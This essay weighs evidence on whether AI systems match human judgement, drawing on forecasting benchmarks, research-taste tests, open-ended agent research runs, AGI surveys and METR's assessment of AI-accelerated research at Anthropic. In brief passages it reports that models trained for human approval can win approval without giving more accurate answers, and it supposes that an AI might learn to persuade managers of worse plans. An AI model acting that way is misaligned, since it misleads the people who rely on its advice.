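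ForecastBench has dataset questions and market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from templates, such as whether a share price will be higher on a certain date. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these in May. The market questions come from websites where people bet on or predict events, and many concern novel, one-off situations. In the spring, the superforecasters still led on these, scoring 0.039 against 0.059 (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). That is roughly the difference between always giving the eventual outcome an 80% chance and always giving it 76%. By July, Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters.

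Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer different questions. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions are, but acknowledges that the adjustment gets less reliable every month. Some superforecasters also complained, in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that developers enter new systems every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by luck. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would answer the first objection much better than any statistical adjustment.

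Forecasters receive the current market price with each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than they would have done by copying that price, and none did better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. AI and human forecasters may therefore perform similarly on market questions partly because both stay near a price that already combines many people's opinions.

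The comparison is fair, since the superforecasters also had the market price and couldn't beat it either. But the result implies less about a decision like the one on the maternity ward, where there is no market price to copy. ForecastBench also supplies the question, the deadline and the rule for deciding the answer. A system this good could probably forecast the town's births as well as anyone the hospital could hire, but the managers would first have to realise that births in the next town mattered too.

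### Research with a score

Unlike forecasters, researchers have to choose what to do next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this skill, which it calls experimental research taste: the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The test consists of eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting the best training data from a large pool of text. In each run, the model under test describes an experiment in words and a separate coding agent carries it out, so that programming ability doesn't affect the result.

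The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each problem, using the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one specialised chip. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each problem and compared how much chip time that expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2.

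Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it typically needed about 17 hours to get as far as the expert did in 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is real but its size is uncertain. Each run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems, but excluding it for everyone barely changed the result.

The best human researchers first repeated an experiment to measure how much its result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for an improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. About 72% of the human submissions combined existing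 methods, 20% tuned a standard one, and 8% modified one.

For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a harder version, in which they didn't tell the model how they would measure success or give it scores along the way. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither fall is statistically significant, and the experts never tried the harder version, so they might have slowed down too. Both models sensibly built their own tests, though the older model's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

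### Research without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent research tasks with no score to work towards. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and access to extra computing to write a paper of conference standard. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results on a six-point scale.

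The authors gave one paper a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject"). *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), an article about Astra's launch, mentions these runs, but the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, not Astra. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same faults.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help, though nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. They went wrong when the first results were disappointing. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that might reveal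 changed data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

Both agents could ask AI reviewers for comments, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

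The two evaluations seem to contradict each other. This is probably not because Opus 5.5 is a better model than Opus 4.8, since Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8 and it came close to the experts.

| | TasteVal | Six-day research runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | A problem with a numerical target | A research question |
| Feedback | A score for each submission | Written comments from AI reviewers |
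| Human standard | Best expert attempt on the same budget | What the original authors would accept at a top conference |
| Time available | 40 hours of chip time within five days | Six days |
| Size | Eight problems | Two papers |
| Result for Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 times the expert's efficiency | 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 |

Much of the difference therefore probably comes from the work itself. Without a score to show at once that an idea has failed and by how much, a researcher has to decide whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small to tell, and the agents did this badly. Multipliers also fell when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, which supports this explanation.

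The human standards also differed. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and nobody tested how far another human researcher would get in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused and that the reviewers criticised their choices more than the quantity of work. This reply is fair, because agents held back by a lack of time would have used all the time they had. Caution is still warranted because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the core team were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed both facts and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

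The AI didn't choose the question in either evaluation. Jaffe and Sherburn say they don't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, and the NeurIPS researchers wrote the questions for the agents. The evidence for expert-level performance is therefore strong when a problem comes with a score and weak when it comes only as a question. These experiments provide no evidence either way about performance when the AI must choose the question itself.

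### What it means to match human judgement

"Matching human judgement" can mean agreeing with most experts, producing work that people prefer when they don't know who made it, or getting better results. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another, especially when experts disagree.

Suppose nine hospital managers vote on a series of yes-or-no decisions, each manager is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 73% of the time. A system that always copies the majority will also be right 73% of the time, and will agree with it in every case. A better system, right 90% of the time, would agree with the majority in only about 69% of cases (0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27). The average manager agrees with the majority 66% of the time, so the better system would score only slightly higher than the average manager on a test based on agreement.

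Experts may also disagree so much that there is no clear majority to match. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers chose the better proposal in each pair, but their first choices predicted other researchers' choices only 53% of the time, little better than tossing a coin. Letting them discuss their scores and keeping only confident choices raised this to 68%. This makes the benchmark's target clearer but leaves out the proposals on which researchers stay divided, where judgement may matter most.

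Another test is whether an AI differs from people more than people differ from one another. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) applies this test to the ordinary meaning of words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Three leading models of 2025 were 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points away from the average human answer. A typical person was 21 to 23 points away, so the models were about as close to the average as an individual is. The University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* similarly reports that AI and human marks on law exams sometimes agreed nearly as well as two sets of marks from the same professor at different times.

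This seems a reasonable standard for the precondition claim, because it doesn't require a machine to agree with experts more than they agree with one another. But it can be too lenient. If managers disagree widely about the ward, almost any answer, even a foolish one, falls within their range.

Blind preference tests don't need an agreed answer, but they reward whatever impresses the reader. Wen and colleagues found that training a model for human approval can raise approval without making its answers more accurate. Replacing human graders with AI creates a different problem, because the models can share a standard that differs from people's. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three models grade AI-written reasoning about human rights cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the people scored 0.09 with one another on how comprehensive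 the reasoning was, and the models scored 0.41. Yet each model's grades were only weakly related to the human consensus, so a developer could not treat the models' agreement with one another as evidence that they matched human judgement.

Results are the best standard where they exist, as they do for forecasts and for TasteVal's experiments. Unlike the other two standards, they can also show that the experts are wrong. But someone has to choose which results count. If an AI's plan for the maternity ward saves money and makes births slightly safer, but young families leave the town, people will disagree about whether the AI did better than the managers would have, even with complete records of what happened.

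Evaluating AI one case at a time also misses the effect of using the same system everywhere. Posner and Saran note that human judges differ in philosophy and method. Forty managers running forty hospitals will make different mistakes, and those who decide later can learn from those who decided earlier. If all forty hospitals use one model, it could do as well as the average manager in each town, yet every ward it wrongly closes could be closed for the same reason.

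## What the claim does to forecasts

A hospital that is training its next managers might want to know how likely an AI is to match a good manager's judgement by 2035. If the precondition claim is right and this requires AGI, the chance can't be higher than the chance of AGI by 2035. Anyone who thinks AGI is decades away can then conclude that a match by 2035 is unlikely, without considering any evidence about judgement itself.

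### Adding up the two routes

A forecaster who isn't certain of the claim has to allow for an AI matching human judgement either with or without AGI:

P(J) = P(J | A) × P(A) + P(J | not A) × P(not A)

J means that an AI matches human judgement in an unstructured domain by the chosen date, A means that AGI exists by then, and P(J | A) is the chance of J if AGI exists. In an invented example, AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, and J has a 70% chance with AGI and a 20% chance without it. The overall chance of J is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 40%. If J strictly requires AGI, the 20% becomes zero and the overall chance falls to 28%.

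A forecaster who is only 50% sure of the claim, and who would give systems short of AGI a 40% chance if it were false, arrives at the same 20%.

The 28% figure applies if accepting the claim leaves the chance of AGI at 40%. A forecaster could instead rule out good judgement without AGI, which had a 12% chance, and scale up the other possibilities in proportion. AGI then becomes about 45% likely and J about 32%, so J is still no more likely than AGI.

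The definition of AGI makes a bigger difference. Suppose the same forecaster has these more detailed beliefs about the best AI of 2035:

| Best AI in 2035 | Chance | Chance that it matches human judgement | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad, but less able overall than an educated adult | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| About as able as an educated adult | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Better than people at every task | 10% | 100% | 10% |

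If "AGI" means any broad system, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use the term, AGI already exists and the claim leaves the forecast at 40%. If AGI has to be as able as an educated adult, the claim lowers the forecast to 28%. If AGI has to beat people at every task, the claim lowers it to 10%. Changing the definition can therefore move the forecast from 40% to 10% without any change in the forecaster's beliefs about machines. It is easy to switch definitions by accident, for instance by accepting the claim with a modest definition in mind and then looking up a date for a much more demanding one.

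### The 2023 survey and its 69-year gap

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from autumn 2023. The survey included one question about when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116.

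The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is strange because occupations consist of tasks. It also appeared in earlier surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of full automation of occupations within 122 years. They gave a much earlier date for AI to do every task.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for occupations and tasks differ, but suggest several possible causes. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when answering about occupations, or may have predicted when employers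 would adopt the machines, although the question was only about what would be feasible.

Other details of wording also mattered. The researchers' combined forecast for a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 17 years away when they named a year, but 34 years away when they gave a probability for each of several fixed years. If thinking about particular jobs makes people more cautious, a question about one difficult decision, such as the one in the maternity ward, might well get a later date than a question about "every task".

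These dates are now mainly of historical interest, and one of the survey's forecasts for single tasks has already failed. The researchers expected AI to take 19 years to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, the longest wait for any of the survey's 39 tasks. Three years later, AI had settled the invariant subspace problem, while expert reviewers were still rejecting papers by the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. Progress was fastest where a program could check the answer, which researchers in 2023 had not expected.

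Using the survey's dates in the formula creates another problem. The questions were about machines in the plural, so a large collection of narrow systems could satisfy them without any single system being general. Machines that could do "every task" would also have matched human judgement, because some tasks need it. A 50% chance of such machines by 2047 is therefore a minimum for J, whereas under the precondition claim the chance of AGI is a maximum.

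Looser definitions provide neither a minimum nor a maximum. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Decisions like the one about the ward could easily be in the remaining 10%.

### Forecasts made in 2026

More recent forecasts differ in both what they predict and when they expect it to happen. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score the prediction "AGI 2027", compares forecasts from three sources: LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute; the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich; and the AI Futures Project, a group that builds mathematical models of AI progress.

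| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Could it happen without good open-ended judgement? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 | Yes, if judgement is in the other 10% |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | An AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Daniel Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 | Yes |
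| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 | Unclear |

The LEAP median looks surprisingly late after three years of rapid progress, but its standard is high and the panel answered before most of the events that shortened other people's forecasts in autumn. The *State of AI Report* scores its own predictions each year. Of last year's ten, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee points out that the AGI prediction will be hard to score because it is the only one of this year's nine without a definition.

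Kokotajlo's date depends heavily on METR's time horizons, the length of task that agents can complete. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date 18 months earlier, from late 2029, partly because Kokotajlo now thought that horizons were doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He also lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an AI would need to replace the engineers, from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, cutting the requirement to a third saves a little over six months (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings). Roughly a third of the shift may therefore come from his revised view of how much ability the job needs. He revised it in response to an impressive new model, and no measurement shows which requirement is correct.

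Forecasting websites have the same trouble with definitions. Metaculus, where members of the public predict future events, has a question about "human-machine intelligence parity". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that it depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A model could answer them all without having to decide what a hospital should try to achieve.

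### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Many forecasters moved their dates forward in November 2026 because of an investigation at Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing researchers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

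The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when the index includes unreleased models. The scores of public models alone could fit a single jump in otherwise steady progress.

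METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, though this figure is very uncertain. Employees' estimates of the speed-up in their work, collected informally on Slack, were as high as twelvefold, but METR considered them very weak evidence. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

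The acceleration METR describes is on "well-specified tasks", so its assessment does not directly estimate how fast models are getting better at decisions like the one about the ward. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and it is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader and less clearly specified work.

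Some of the resulting forecasts go much further than a constant doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, within a year. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in the year to October 2026. In a simple version of the arithmetic, if the next two years' worth takes six months, the two years' worth after that takes three months, and so on, the endless series adds up to twelve months.

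No real process can keep halving forever, so the forecast depends on what stops the halving and when. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He adds that people who give dates are often talking about different events.

### Whether the speed-up reaches judgement

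There are good reasons to expect faster AI research to bring some improvement in judgement. It can produce the better graders and longer memory that judgement seems to need, as well as better methods for mathematics and code. METR found similar exponential trends in several kinds of work besides software, though the level of ability differed widely between them. A skill that starts far behind but improves at the same rate will still reach a manager's level, but later.

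Recent forecasts also suggest that caution can be a mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had also underestimated progress. But he could score forecasts only against measured results, so the comparison supports predicting faster progress in measurable skills more strongly than in judgement.

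The trend may not carry over to unstructured domains. Naam argues that benchmarks favour cut-and-dried tasks because a program has to be able to mark them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, and traced it to reasoning models. Those models get much of their ability from training with automatic checks. If such training is causing the acceleration, work that can't be checked automatically should benefit less.

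METR's update of 20 November is consistent with this, since models improved on checkable tasks but designed no useful evaluations. Newsroom America gives no figure for how models' work on the open-ended tasks has changed over time, and Kinniment and colleagues had only just added those tasks. A forecaster can't double the rate of improvement on them because nobody has measured it yet.

Judgement may also improve more slowly because it takes time to find out whether decisions were good. Suppose that, at the old pace of research, an AI would need ten years to match an experienced manager at hospital strategy, with five years spent on research and five on waiting for the results of real decisions. Doubling the speed of research would shorten this to 7.5 years, and even instant research would leave the five years of waiting.

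Developers could avoid most of the wait by training models on experienced managers' opinions of different plans. That would bring back the risk Wen and colleagues demonstrated, that a model learns to win approval without giving better answers. This training might still be enough to match managers, who also learn more from one another's opinions than from the long-term results of closing wards.

Some carry-over therefore seems more likely than none. The sharp rise in scores on freelance projects shows that progress isn't confined to work that a program can mark. But applying Anthropic's doubling directly to judgement would assume an answer to the question in dispute. Forecasters who use it should raise their estimate for judgement less than their estimate for coding, and treat the size of the difference as a guess.

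### AGI as a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to build forecasts around the arrival of AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders knew when they had succeeded and whose effects were immediate. They argue that there is no level of ability at which something special happens. If a company announced that it had built AGI, they say, businesses and governments would have no new reason to act.

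Narayanan and Kapoor divide definitions of AGI into three types and find a problem with each. Whether a system meets a definition based on economic impact depends on the world as much as on the machine. For example, an AI can't outperform medical researchers unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't allow. Definitions based on humanlike internal workings are hard to test, and AI may change the world long before it meets them. Definitions based on benchmark scores encourage developers to raise the scores without making systems more useful.

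If this is right, dividing the future into "AGI" and "no AGI" gives the precondition claim more importance than it deserves. A system just below the AGI threshold would judge about as well as one just above it. The 70% and 20% in the formula are averages over very different systems, including some far above or far below the threshold. A forecaster would learn more by estimating when AI will have particular abilities, such as noticing that a brief leaves out something important.

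The businesses with the most at stake seem to have reached a similar view. natlikethat reports in *Why there is no AGI* that Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in April 2026. The old version let OpenAI's board end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI, whereas the new one uses a fixed date in 2032.

Most of the essay concerns the effects of AI, which depend on adoption as well as ability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and computing, which took decades to spread through the economy because businesses had to reorganise and people had to learn new skills. So even if an AI matched good managers in 2035, hospitals might keep human managers in charge for many years. A hospital planning its training also needs a forecast of adoption, which the formula for J doesn't provide.

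Their argument is weakest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They expected bottlenecks such as cost, computing power and the slow collection of real-world data to limit it, but acknowledged that they could be wrong. METR found no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident. If progress did accelerate sharply, there could be a sudden change, but it might not coincide with AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-improvement could begin before AGI or long after it, and an AI that excelled at AI research could still be poor at advising a hospital board.

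### Observations that should change a forecast

How far a result should move the 40% forecast depends on how much more likely that result is if AI will match human judgement by 2035 than if it won't. If METR repeats its test and finds some of the AI-designed evaluations useful, that result might have a 60% chance in the first case and a 30% chance in the second. The odds would then double from 2:3 to 4:3, and the forecast would rise to 57%. A new record in competitive programming might have a 95% chance in the first case and a 90% chance in the second, which would raise the forecast only to about 41%. These chances are guesses, but they illustrate why a string of impressive records can be weak evidence about judgement.

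| Observation | Effect on the forecast | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's staff begin to find AI-designed evaluations useful | Up | Designing one means deciding what is worth measuring |
| AI matches superforecasters on what would follow from a decision | Up | Choosing a plan means comparing what would happen under each one |
| Agents become much more reliable on companies' own short tasks | Up, modestly | Hospital boards often can't spot a bad paper for themselves |
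| A specialist system matches good managers but is poor at most other work | Up, with no ceiling from AGI | It would refute the precondition claim for that domain |
| Benchmark progress stays fast, but experts keep rejecting AI research that had no score to guide it | Down | The speed-up would seem to stop at work with automatic checks |
| Managers prefer AI plans to their own, but the plans they adopt turn out worse | Down | The AI would have learned to persuade |
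| A company announces AGI | Almost none | The company can choose the definition |
| AI proves another famous theorem | Very little | A program can check a proof |

AI matches superforecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but it may be worse at forecasting the effects of decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions and expected it to improve gradually. They hoped to have a better measure within a few months.

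The managers need to know what difference closing the maternity ward would make, and even a good conditional forecast may not show this. Towns that lose their maternity wards are often shrinking already, so a forecaster could correctly predict that a town will have fewer children if its ward closes, even though the closure isn't the cause.
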